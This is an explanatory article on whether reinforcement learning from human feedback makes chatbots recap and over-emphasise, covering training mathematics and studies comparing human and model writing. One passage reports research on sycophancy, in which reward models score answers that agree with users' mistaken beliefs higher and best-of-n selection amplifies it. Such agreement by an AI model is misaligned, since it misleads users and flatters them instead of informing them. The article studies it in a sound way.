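# Why reinforcement learning from human feedback can make long answers repeat and summarise themselves

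## The habit of recapping and the proposed explanation

Chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, often repeat the same point several times in a long answer, state each point in flat, confident sentences, and end with a summary. One proposed explanation is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which developers adjust a model so that its answers score well on a learned measure of what human raters prefer. On this account, raters favour repetition and emphasis, or at least don't mark answers down for them, and training turns this mild preference into a fixed habit. Researchers have tested parts of this explanation, but no experiment appears to have isolated human ratings as a cause of this kind of repetition.

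Here is an invented answer to a question about rusty pans, with letters where the habits appear.

> Cast-iron pans rust because water reaches bare metal. A layer of baked-on oil, called seasoning, keeps the water off, and soaking the pan or scrubbing it with steel wool strips that layer away. (a) So rust appears when water reaches bare metal.
>
> Dry the pan on a warm hob for two minutes after washing, then wipe it with a few drops of oil. (b) This step matters. It is the difference between a pan that lasts and a pan that fails.
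>
> (c) In short, rust comes from water on bare metal, and drying and oiling the pan prevents it.

A recap is a passage that repeats what the same text has already said and adds nothing new, and a closing recap is one that comes at the end. The sentence at (a) is a recap that ends its paragraph by restating the opening sentence. The summary at (c), which ends the answer, is also a recap. The two sentences at (b) add no instruction. They are examples of declarative emphasis, which means stating points flatly and confidently and stressing their importance, often in short sentences that sound like verdicts. The recaps take up 25 of the answer's 96 words, and the emphasis takes up another 17.

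Emphasis is sometimes right, as in a warning never to mix bleach with ammonia. Recaps can also help, for example when someone opens a long manual at chapter nine without having read chapter two, or listens to a lecture and cannot turn back a page. Research on teaching partly supports this. *Two types of redundancy in multimedia learning*, a literature review, concludes that presenting the same content twice, for instance in an animation and its narration, hinders learners who already know the subject but may help novices with complex material. *Using commonly-available technologies to create online multimedia lessons* advises teachers not to put their narration on screen as text, but makes an exception for abridged summaries. Both papers concern lessons with sound and pictures, so they apply to a chatbot's answer only by analogy. The pan answer takes less than half a minute to read, so its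 reader has little use for a reminder of how it began.

Deciding when useful restatement becomes waste takes judgment, but researchers have written workable rules. In *Beyond Correctness*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test of 2,415 prompts with images and had an AI judge check the answers for several faults, including unnecessary repetition. They count it as a fault if an answer restates one conclusion in its analysis, summary and final line without adding information, but they allow limited repetition for emphasis, or a single closing sentence that restates the result of a derivation. Under these rules, the ending at (c) would probably pass on its own. With (a) in place, the answer gives the cause of rust three times in under a hundred words, so it would probably fail. When Wang and colleagues compared candidate judges with human annotators, the judges were more reliable on repetition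 than on faults such as self-contradiction, because repetition is visible in the wording.

### How developers turn a base model into a chatbot

Training begins with pretraining. Developers gather an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this across the whole collection. To write with the finished model, a computer picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

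A model with only this training is a base model. It continues text, which is not quite the same as answering. Given the question "How do I stop a cast-iron pan from rusting?", it might produce good advice or four more questions about pans, since plenty of web pages are lists of questions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) drew the same distinction between the objective of predicting the next token of a web page and that of following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

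Pretraining also takes no account of quality. As Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, pointed out, a model trained to imitate human text has to assign probability to bad writing along with good, and the training draws no distinction between an invented fact and a poor choice of synonym. For recaps the consequence is simple. Suppose that one in five essays of some type ends with a summary. A well-trained base model that writes essays of that type will end roughly one in five of them with a summary, and nothing in pretraining pushes the share higher. (Repetition can also arise from the way a computer picks tokens. Stiennon and colleagues mention beam search, a procedure that looks for highly probable sequences and sometimes yields repetitive text, with no rater involved.)

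RLHF came later, and researchers first used it to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games, then models that summarise text. Lambert (2025), in the introductory book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces its roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Ouyang and colleagues applied RLHF to OpenAI's GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT, and their version became the standard method. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

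The process starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A team of 40 contractors wrote responses to prompts, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts in all. The responses averaged 38 tokens, perhaps two sentences, for the contractors' own prompts and 88 tokens for customers' prompts, so few of them can have had much room for a recap.

To collect preferences, the developers next had models generate four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a contractor ranked each set from best to worst. A ranking yields preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. Four ranked answers make six pairs and nine make 36. Developers collect comparisons because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, people find it comparatively easy to tell a good answer from a bad one. The developers told the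 InstructGPT contractors, at least for the final evaluations, that a helpful answer does not ramble or repeat information from the question. If raters favour recaps despite such instructions, the reason may be how answers strike them as they read.

The developers then train a reward model on the preference pairs. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, and training adjusts it until the answer the rater preferred usually scores higher. People disagree about which answer is better, and even the researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. A reward model therefore reflects tendencies across many labels, including tendencies that no rater would defend as a rule. In a post quoted by Willison (2024), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the reward model a "vibe check", a stand-in for what looks good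 to people.

Reinforcement learning is the last stage. The SFT model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the SFT model to make high-scoring answers more probable. No human reads these answers. Each answer gets a single score for the whole text, so training initially reinforces a recap at the end of a good answer along with everything before it. Over many samples, training can still reflect the recap's own effect on the score if answers with a recap consistently score higher or lower than similar answers without one.

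If this process runs unchecked, the model drifts toward strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty from the reward when the model's output probabilities move away from those of the reference model, which is the model from which reinforcement learning started. The strength of the penalty is written β. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto one type of output and keeps its outputs similar to those on which the reward model was trained. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, suspect that it also suppresses pathological repetition, because the starting model would rarely produce such text. But if the reference model already writes fluent closing summaries fairly often, writing them more often adds little to the penalty.

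RLHF is now one part of post-training, which covers all training after pretraining. Other methods include direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which scores answers by something a program can check, such as whether a mathematical result is correct. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, note that current models' stylistic quirks may come from either RLHF or RLVR, and that rewarding the right answer does not necessarily reward clarity.

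### The explanation as four links

The proposed explanation is a chain of four claims, and researchers can test each of them separately:

1. Raters or reward models favour answers with recaps and declarative emphasis, or fail to penalise them.
2. Training amplifies this preference.
3. The trained model shows the habits more than its base model does.
4. Changing the reward changes the habits.

The first claim could mean that raters like recaps or, more weakly, that they merely overlook them. Training can amplify recaps directly only if raters like them. Otherwise, recaps would have to spread by accompanying something else that raters do like, and length is the obvious candidate. Lambert observes that average users often prefer longer, complete answers, which can seem more thorough or trustworthy to someone judging quickly, and that RLHF makes models wordier as a result. A recap is about the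 easiest way to lengthen an answer, since it requires no new facts.

There is also some reason to take the strong form seriously. Fenesi and Kim (2014), in *Learners misperceive the benefits of redundant text in multimedia learning*, showed 80 psychology students a nine-minute narrated lesson about hunger. For half of the lesson, the slides carried the narration word for word. For the other half, they carried only a few key words, with pictures for some students and without for others. Students in the group that saw pictures rated their understanding of the word-for-word half at 3.15 out of 4, against 2.3 for the other half, but scored 63% against 76% on questions that required them to apply the material. The group without pictures showed the same reversal, although its members recognised more facts after the word-for-word slides. Text that duplicates speech as it happens is not a recap,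 but a rater comparing two answers relies on much the same sense of having understood that the duplicated text raised in this experiment.

Amplification is harder to establish, because a style can become more common as ratings rise without causing the rise. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), for example, reports that RLHF increased both evaluators' satisfaction and the amount of empty rhetoric in a model's answers. To show amplification, a researcher would need to measure how strongly the ratings favour a habit and then how much the habit grows during training.

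Comparing a chatbot's answers with its base model's answers to the same prompts cannot settle the third claim, because the chatbot has had both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and training on preferences, and either could cause a difference. Lambert prints a more useful pair of answers to the question of what RLHF is. Both come from the Tülu 3 family of open models, one after SFT alone and the other after further training with a form of DPO that corrects for length. The second answer is longer and has numbered points and headings. Its opening sentence explains that humans provide the rewards in place of a pre-specified reward function, and its first numbered point repeats this. However, neither answer ends with a recap, and one pair of answers cannot establish a trend.

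Evidence that changing the reward changes the habits would come closest to showing a cause. Wang and colleagues trained image-and-text models with a reward for correct answers, then added penalties for repetition and three other faults, and the share of answers with at least one of the four faults fell. This kind of result shows that developers can train a habit away, but not whether human ratings caused it. A stronger test would change only how raters score recaps. Without such a test, the habits might instead come from imitating the example answers in SFT, from the conventions of human essays in pretraining, or from the usefulness of recaps in keeping a long text coherent as the model writes it.

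## How a slight preference among raters can become a fixed habit

Arithmetic partly explains amplification, the second of the four links. The known solutions to the pretraining and RLHF training objectives show why pretraining leaves a habit at its existing frequency and why RLHF can multiply that frequency even when raters only slightly prefer the habit.

### Pretraining reproduces the frequency of recaps

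At every token of the training text, a base model incurs a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Pretraining minimises the average:

loss = average of −log p(next token | text so far)

A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, and a confident wrong one costs a great deal. Now consider all the places where an essay of some type could either stop or go on to a closing recap, and suppose that a share q of the essays go on. If the model gives the recap a probability of p, its average loss on that choice is

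L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q, zero when they are equal, and positive when p is above q. The loss is therefore lowest when the model recaps exactly as often as comparable documents do. In the earlier example, where one essay in five ends with a summary, the loss is 0.50 for a model that gives recaps a 20% chance, 0.53 at 30% and 2.81 at 97%. The same holds for every choice of token, because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal those of the text, as *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) sets out.

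Real base models only approximate this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that base models are often well calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match actual frequencies, while post-trained models may not be. But *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier evidence that a model's choice of tokens becomes too random as a text grows. Because a recap comes at the end, a model may produce one more or less often than the training text does, and this evidence doesn't indicate which.

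### From a preference to a probability

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts the scores of two answers into the probability that a rater prefers one of them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it as

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where r is the score. Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 0.5 gives 62%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. To fit the scores, developers minimise the average of −log P over the raters' actual choices. This is the same kind of loss as in pretraining, with the winning answer in place of the next token. If raters choose an answer with a closing recap over an otherwise identical answer in 62% of pairs, a well-fitted reward model will therefore add 0.5 for the recap.

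Reinforcement learning then looks for the model that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π(y) is the trained model's probability of writing answer y, and π₀(y) is the reference model's. The KL divergence is the average of log π(y) − log π₀(y) over the answers that the trained model writes, and it is zero when the two models agree. Rafailov and colleagues give the solution:

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

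The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, and Z rescales the results so that they sum to one. Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats it as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

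The following example is invented. A reference model closes 20% of its answers with a recap, a recap adds 0.5 to the reward, and the answers are otherwise alike. If p is the share of answers with a recap after training, the part of the objective that depends on p is

0.5p − β [p log(p/0.2) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/0.8)]

Setting its slope to zero gives

log(p/(1 − p)) = log(0.2/0.8) + 0.5/β

Training multiplies the odds of a recap, which start at 1 to 4, by exp(0.5/β). The table gives the resulting share of answers with a recap, and the results for raters who are indifferent to recaps or slightly dislike them.

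| β | Recap adds 0.5 (preferred in 62% of pairs) | Recap adds nothing (50%) | Recap costs 0.5 (38%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 20% | 13% |
| 0.25 | 65% | 20% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 20% | 0.2% |

At β = 0.1, if raters prefer the answer with a recap in 62 of every 100 comparisons, training produces a model that ends nearly every answer with one. If they prefer the answer without a recap in 62 of every 100, training removes almost all recaps. If raters overlook recaps, 20% of answers still end with one, the same as before training.

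The KL penalty does little to stop the rise when β is small. The reference model already recaps 20% of the time, so even if the trained model recapped every time, the divergence would be only log 5, or about 1.6. At β = 0.1 the penalty is then 0.16, while the average reward rises by 0.4. At β = 1 the penalty would be 1.6, more than the gain in reward, so the trained model stays much closer to the reference.

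*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 51% of raters prefer one of two answers. A model that simply maximises reward, with no KL penalty, gives that answer every time. A KL penalty softens this, but Xiao and colleagues show that the trained model need not match the raters' proportions even if the reward model represents their preferences perfectly. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, likewise conclude that with a weak penalty the objective itself tends to favour a narrow range of outputs. If so, a model that always recaps may be correctly optimising the objective its developers set.

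Values of β as low as those in the table are used in practice. Singhal and colleagues used 0.04 as standard and 0.12 as a strong penalty, and found that training did not converge at still larger values. The recap in the invented example would appear in more than 99.9% of answers at 0.04 and in 94% at 0.12. (This comparison assumes that rewards are on the Bradley-Terry scale, because the effect depends on the reward divided by β.) Their reward models favoured longer answers, and tripling the penalty had mixed effects on length. On a set of general questions, the average fell from 230 tokens to 120, close to the starting model's 100. On technical questions it fell only from 257 to 250, and on dialogues it rose from 94 to 97. Such small changes are consistent with the formula, because a habit that is near its maximum at one value of β can stay near it at three times that value.

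All this shows what training could do with a slight preference for recaps. It is no evidence that raters have one.

### Several recaps in one answer

The same arithmetic applies to recaps inside the text. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an answer has five paragraph breaks and the reference model writes a recap at each with a probability of 10%. The average answer contains 0.5 recaps. Suppose also that each recap adds 0.2 to the reward, which corresponds to raters preferring an answer with one more recap in 55% of pairs. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a recap at each break by exp(2), or about 7.4, which raises the probability from 10% to 45%. The average answer now contains about 2.25 recaps, and the share of answers with three or more rises from under 1% to 41%.

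A single score for the whole answer can discourage a third recap only if answers with three recaps score lower than similar answers with two. A reader who welcomes one reminder may be tired of the third. But if raters who compare such answers still lean slightly toward the one with more recaps, or if the reward model generalises from the first recap to the rest, the third raises the score as the others do. A single score is also hard to trace to particular choices, a problem that *SCAR* (2025) tries to reduce by dividing the reward among parts of an answer. This difficulty can make learning slower and noisier, but it doesn't change which behaviour gets the highest reward.

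The reward also depends on only one prompt and one answer, so it is no lower when a model ends every answer the same way. A rater might reasonably like a recap in one answer out of five but find recaps tiresome if every answer had one. A reward model that scores answers one at a time cannot represent that dislike of repetition across answers.

How much an answer repeats itself depends on how raters judge the later recaps. If they like the first and are indifferent to the rest, the average number of recaps rises only to about 1.0 per answer at β = 0.1. The share of answers with two or more recaps still rises from 8% to 17%, because each of these answers also contains the first recap that raters like. If each recap after the first lowers the reward by 0.2, that share falls to about 2%. To stop repetition within an answer, raters have to mark it down and the reward model has to learn that penalty.

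### Testing the assumptions

The 2.25 figure also assumes that writing one recap doesn't make the next more likely. Real recaps may come in clusters, since a model that has started writing in a lecturing style will probably continue. In the extreme case, 10% of the reference model's answers recap at all five breaks and the rest never do. The starting average is still 0.5 recaps per answer, but an answer in the recapping style now earns all five rewards, a total of 1.0. At β = 0.1, more than 99.9% of answers would have all five recaps.

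A more doubtful assumption is that answers with and without recaps are otherwise alike. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive a formula that doesn't need this assumption. They study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, but the formula holds for any feature that an answer either has or lacks. For recaps, it compares the average of exp(r/β) among the reference model's answers that contain a recap with the average among those that don't. If the first average is higher, recaps become more common, even if the answers containing them score higher only because they are longer.

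When β is small, this average gives great weight to exceptional answers, so whether recaps become more or less common can depend on β. Suppose that 95% of recapped answers score 0.1 below answers without a recap, while the other 5% are excellent and score 0.8 above them. Recapped answers then score worse on average. At β = 1 their share falls from 20% to 19.5%, but at β = 0.1 it rises to 97%, almost entirely because of the excellent 5%. These numbers are invented too, but Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible.

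Raters may also prefer familiar text. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates the strength of this preference, α, at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model used to measure familiarity. It shows that the preference raises each answer's probability under the reference model to the power 1 + α/β, before other rewards are counted. This strengthens whatever the reference model already does most. As a rough illustration, if "recap" and "no recap" were the only two possible answers, with α = 0.57 and β = 1, recaps that start at 20% would fall to 10%, and those that start at 60% would rise to 65%. A preference for familiar text would therefore favour recaps only if most answers already had them before reinforcement learning began.

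Developers often stop training before it reaches the optimum, which would leave the share of recaps somewhere between the starting value and the predicted one. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping early reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it, because training is still moving toward the same target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training can also overshoot. If β is small and the model cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly, training tends to concentrate on even fewer answers than the formula predicts. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models produce more varied text than the text they should match, so this narrowing is not inevitable.

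Replacing reinforcement learning with DPO changes the method but not the target. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula for the optimum so that it gives the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities:

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

They then put this into the Bradley-Terry formula, where Z cancels because it is the same for both answers to a prompt. This gives the loss that DPO minimises. In the invented example, where raters prefer the recap in 62% of pairs, this loss is lowest when the log odds of a recap have risen by 0.5/β, as before.

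### Evidence from other habits

Shapira and colleagues used sycophancy to test whether differences in reward predict the direction in which a model's behaviour changes. They took many factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and for each one had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They then scored all the answers with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Next, the researchers had a model write several new answers to each question and kept only the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy increased on the questions where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others, as the reward differences predicted. Picking the best of several answers is not reinforcement learning, but it similarly favours answers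 that score higher.

OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in unrelated answers. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward meant for good answers happened to favour metaphors about such creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so goblins came up about 78 times as often in its responses as in others. Its playful style may account for some of the gap. The habit also spread to other answers through a feedback loop in training. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins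 and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

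## Recaps and emphasis in finished texts by people and models

This section examines the evidence that chatbots recap and emphasise more than people do. Several groups of researchers have compared texts by people with texts that models wrote on the same subjects. They did not count recaps, but they measured related features, such as how an article ends and whether a narrator spells out the point of a story. The evidence on emphasis is more mixed, partly because a confident tone is easy to mistake for a firm opinion.

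### How articles end

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, gave annotators 300 nonfiction articles, each shorter than about a thousand words. Half came from eight American publications, including the New York Times and Scientific American. The other half were versions of the same articles written by OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, based on the title, the subtitle and a target length. The annotators did not know that the articles came in pairs. They labelled each one as human or AI, highlighted their clues and wrote a paragraph explaining the decision.

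Four annotators who rarely or never used chatbots for writing did little better than chance. They labelled 57% of the AI articles in the first batch as AI, but also about 52% of the human ones. Five others, mostly editors and proofreaders who often worked with chatbots, did far better without any training in the task. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles. But the researchers had chosen four of the five by testing ten experienced candidates, so the result shows what a skilled reader can notice and is weak evidence about the average ChatGPT user.

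Russell and colleagues paid these experts to list the clues they used and compiled the lists into a guidebook. According to its section on conclusions, AI text always ends neatly instead of just stopping, and its conclusions are often too long and summarise everything the article has covered. One expert described going to the end of a GPT-4o article and recognising the AI there.

"Always" is surely too strong, and the guidebook records impressions rather than counts. The closest thing to a count is GPT-4o's sorting of the experts' 1,500 explanations by type of clue. Conclusions came up in 13.1% of the explanations and vocabulary in 53.1%. These figures cover human articles as well as AI ones, so 13.1% is not the share of AI articles that end with a recap. That share could be much higher, because an expert who had already noticed suspicious words early in an article had little need to mention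 its conclusion.

For one batch, GPT-4o reworded its own articles sentence by sentence. The experts still noticed cheerful summary conclusions, as expected, since rewording sentences doesn't remove a summary. For another batch, o1-pro received the guidebook and an instruction not to summarise the article at the end. The experts' majority vote still identified all 30 of these articles as AI-generated, though other clues may have given them away.

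The one AI article that fooled the majority is about the search for a ninth planet. Its opening paragraph says that new telescopes may either locate the planet or put the idea to rest. A later section works through both outcomes, and near the end a quoted astronomer says that the telescope will either find the planet or lay the mystery to rest. The article repeats its opening point, but because the repetition is in a quotation, even a practised reader may take it for reporting.

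### Stories that explain their themes

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) studied short stories, where recaps might seem unlikely because there is no thesis to restate. It took 10,272 published stories and used a model to infer a writing prompt from each. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 then wrote stories from these prompts. After a few refusals, there were 61,608 stories, including the originals, averaging about 4,750 words.

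To find out how the stories differed, the researchers set aside 100 prompts and had GPT-5.1 reduce each of the six versions per prompt to a structured outline of elements such as characters, events and setting. GPT-5.1 then compared the outlines and proposed questions that might tell the sources apart, each with a fixed set of answers. Removing duplicates left 304 questions, which Gemini 3 Flash answered for every story in the collection.

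*StoryScope* found that the narrator comments explicitly on the story's themes, beyond what the characters themselves think, in 77% of the AI stories and 52% of the human ones. The AI stories also scored 3.94 on a five-point scale of how openly a story states its themes or morals, against 3.28 for the human stories. The paper gives the example of a character's grief, which typically ends with the narrator stating the lesson learned.

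Stating a story's lesson after the events that illustrate it is very close to a recap. But the question also covers narrators who comment on a theme early or offer an interpretation that the events left open. Just over half of the narrators in the human-written stories also commented on their themes, so the models exaggerate something that published authors often do.

Length does not explain the gap. The human stories averaged about 6,400 words, and the AI stories roughly 4,600. Claude and GPT wrote slightly more than the human average, but the other three models wrote only about half as much. A longer story has more room for at least one remark about its theme, so length alone should have raised the human figure.

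The answers depend on Gemini's reading of the stories. Two people checked 240 answers, 20 from each of 12 stories. Their agreement with Gemini averaged 0.84 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, and their agreement with each other was 0.74. This is reassuring about the method in general, but such a small sample is limited evidence about any single question.

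Professional writers call some of this redundant exposition, meaning explanation the text does not need. It is one of seven kinds of fault that Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu's *Can AI Writing Be Salvaged?* (2025) lists for editors of AI prose, along with others such as clichés and purple prose. The *StoryScope* researchers had Gemini edit 278 of its own stories using this list and 25 examples from professional writers. They then ran a classifier that distinguishes human stories from AI ones by their narrative features, ignoring style. Its score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%, so line editing evidently left most of the AI stories' construction intact. But the classifier uses 257 features, so its score does not show whether the narrators still explained their themes.

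### What follows the evidence in an essay

Opinion essays are closer to the long answers that people request from chatbots. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, collected 1,039 short essays from 195 New York Times debates and 448 longer ones from 61 Boston Review forums. They then had five models write on the same questions: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7. In the simplest condition, each model saw only the question and a target length, which was about 350 words for the New York Times debates, where the human median was 352.

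Gemini 3 Flash labelled every paragraph by its role in the argument. The labels included thesis (the essay's position), support (reasons or evidence), implication (a consequence or takeaway) and proposal (a recommended course of action). Others covered objections, replies to objections, concessions and attempts to recast the question. A paragraph could have several labels or none. Kim and colleagues then calculated how often one role followed another.

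| Next paragraph after support | New York Times, people | New York Times, models | Boston Review, people | Boston Review, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More support | 50.5% | 36.0% | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| A proposal | 12.3% | 29.4% | 7.2% | 17.7% |

In both collections, people were more likely to follow evidence with more evidence, while models moved on to a recommendation more than twice as often as people did. Runs of three support paragraphs made up 13.2% of three-paragraph sequences in the human essays from the New York Times and 5.3% in the models' essays. Giving a model a writer's main argument, background and tone did not remove the pattern.

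An essay that ends on a proposal does not necessarily end on a recap, though. If an essay argues that teenagers sleep too little because school starts too early, a last paragraph that recommends moving the first lesson to nine o'clock adds something, while one that repeats the argument does not. The labels do not separate the two reliably, because none of them stands for repetition. A closing summary would probably be labelled a thesis or an implication. If an essay demands a nine o'clock start in both its first and last paragraphs, the last could be labelled a proposal even though it is really a recap. The models' essays did tend to open with a direct claim and end with a proposal, so this may happen fairly often, but the transitions cannot show how often.

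The labels are also rough. Two of the researchers independently labelled 83 paragraphs and chose exactly the same roles for 54.2% of them. Gemini matched their agreed answers for 51.3%. Random mistakes usually make two groups look more alike, so they are unlikely to have created differences this large, but a systematic tendency to label model prose as proposals could have. Paragraph length also affects the results, because a writer who puts the same evidence into fewer, longer paragraphs will have fewer transitions from one supporting paragraph to another. The safest conclusion is that models reach their recommendations sooner than people do. The results don't establish how often either group recaps.

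### A confident tone and a firm position

The experts in the ChatGPT study also noticed emphasis. Their second most common type of clue was sentence structure, including patterns such as "not only this but also that", which appeared in 35.9% of explanations. Their guidebook lists "it's important to note" and "it's crucial to" as typical AI phrases, both of which mark a point as important without adding anything to it.

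Rhetoricians use the term epanorthosis for correcting a statement in order to replace it with a stronger one, as in "Drying the pan is not a chore but a rescue". *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) measures how often three sizes of Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) use such corrections. The models wrote short texts in eight genres from prompts that mentioned no rhetorical figure, and seven of the genres had human texts for comparison. The count covers "not X, but Y", "not only X but Y" and the version that splits the correction into two sentences. For each genre, an index divides the model's rate by the human one:

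index = corrections per 10,000 words by the model / corrections per 10,000 words by people

An index of 1 matches human use. The models used the figure too much in some genres and too little in others, so a simple average could hide the problem. For example, if a model uses the figure twice as often as people in one genre (an index of 2) and half as often in another (0.5), the logarithms of the indices are 0.69 and −0.69, which average to zero. The paper therefore averages the absolute values of the logarithms, which gives an error of 0.69 in this example.

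General wordiness does not seem to explain the overuse, because the models used fewer neutral connecting words than people did. In speeches, the models' rate was 1.5 and people's was 7.5 for the same amount of text. However, the count covers only part of the figure, and all three models come from one company and share the same post-training process.

The underuse conflicts with the simplest version of the explanation, which assumes that a base model matches human use in every genre and that raters slightly favour emphatic corrections everywhere. Training would then push every index above 1, so an index below 1 means that at least one of those assumptions is wrong. Raters may favour these corrections only in some genres, or a trained model may use a similar amount of emphasis in every genre, whereas people reserve it for the genres that call for it.

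Emphasis can also exceed the support for a claim. Bakhshi (2026) tested whether the intensity of a text's rhetoric is in proportion to the grounds for its claims, comparing 225 argumentative texts (about 600,000 tokens) by human experts, human non-experts and language models. The study found a pattern that is consistent across models and distinguishes their texts from the human ones.

A model that uses more emphasis doesn't necessarily take firmer positions. "Make no mistake, the link between money and happiness is complex, and that complexity matters" is emphatic, but it avoids the question and commits its writer to almost nothing. "I suspect money helps a bit, mostly by getting rid of bills" takes a side, even though it is tentative.

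Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They let 55 of them, chosen at random, use GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, however they liked. Of these, 28 wrote most of the essay themselves or didn't use the model, and the other 27 had it generate much of their text. GPT-4o then labelled each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the 27 who relied on the model than among the people without access. This is a relative increase, so a neutral share of 20%, for example, would become about 34%.

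Participants were randomly assigned access to the model, but they chose how heavily to use it. Those with no strong view about money might have been quicker to hand over the writing, and would perhaps have written neutral essays anyway. The groups were also small. *Argument Collapse* found a similar pattern without this self-selection, because its models wrote whole essays by themselves. In debates with two clear sides, 76.1% of the human essays took a strong position, compared with 63.4% of the models' essays. Kim and colleagues also found that the models' supporting arguments were more often hedged and general, for instance citing what "research indicates" where a person might name a particular hurricane.

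The heavy users in the happiness experiment found their essays less creative and less in their own voice than the people without access did, but were about as satisfied with them. A person can therefore approve of a text while noticing that its style is wrong. This matters for reward models that learn from approval.

Abdulhai and colleagues also separated tone from position using 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their first drafts after feedback from a human expert, and the researchers asked three models to revise the same drafts. The students' revisions changed the share of emotional words by less than 5% in most categories. The models' general revisions increased positive words by 37–54% and negative words by 24–38%, so the language became stronger in both directions. The models also used more analytical wording and far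 fewer pronouns, which made the essays sound less personal.

One revision shows how the tone of an essay can harden while its position stays the same. A student set out the arguments for and against self-driving cars, granted that both sides made valid points, and concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks. GPT-5 mini removed the remark about valid points and began with the claim that "a careful assessment shows" that the benefits outweigh the risks. It then listed the benefits and ended by calling continued investment and deployment "the responsible course". The student gave the conclusion only at the end, but the revision gives it at the start and returns to it at the end, which adds emphasis and something close to a recap. The researchers chose this example as an illustration, so it cannot show how common such edits are. In other examples the position changed too, and the edited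 essays tended to move toward support for self-driving cars. Models therefore do not always make an essay more neutral, and the direction of the change may depend on the subject and the request.

### Several possible causes for the same gap

Every model in these studies had already been through pretraining and post-training, so its finished texts show the combined effects of both stages and the prompt. For example, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer asked for articles that a lay audience could easily understand, which may itself encourage a tidy ending.

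The human texts are not a neutral baseline either. The articles came from professional publications, the stories from published collections, and the opinion essays from invited contributors. Many of these writers had editors, who readily cut closing summaries when space is short. A base model learns from a much wider range of text, including school essays and how-to pages that end with summaries. A chatbot that wrote like an average web page could therefore recap more than a New York Times journalist, even if post-training had not increased its recapping.

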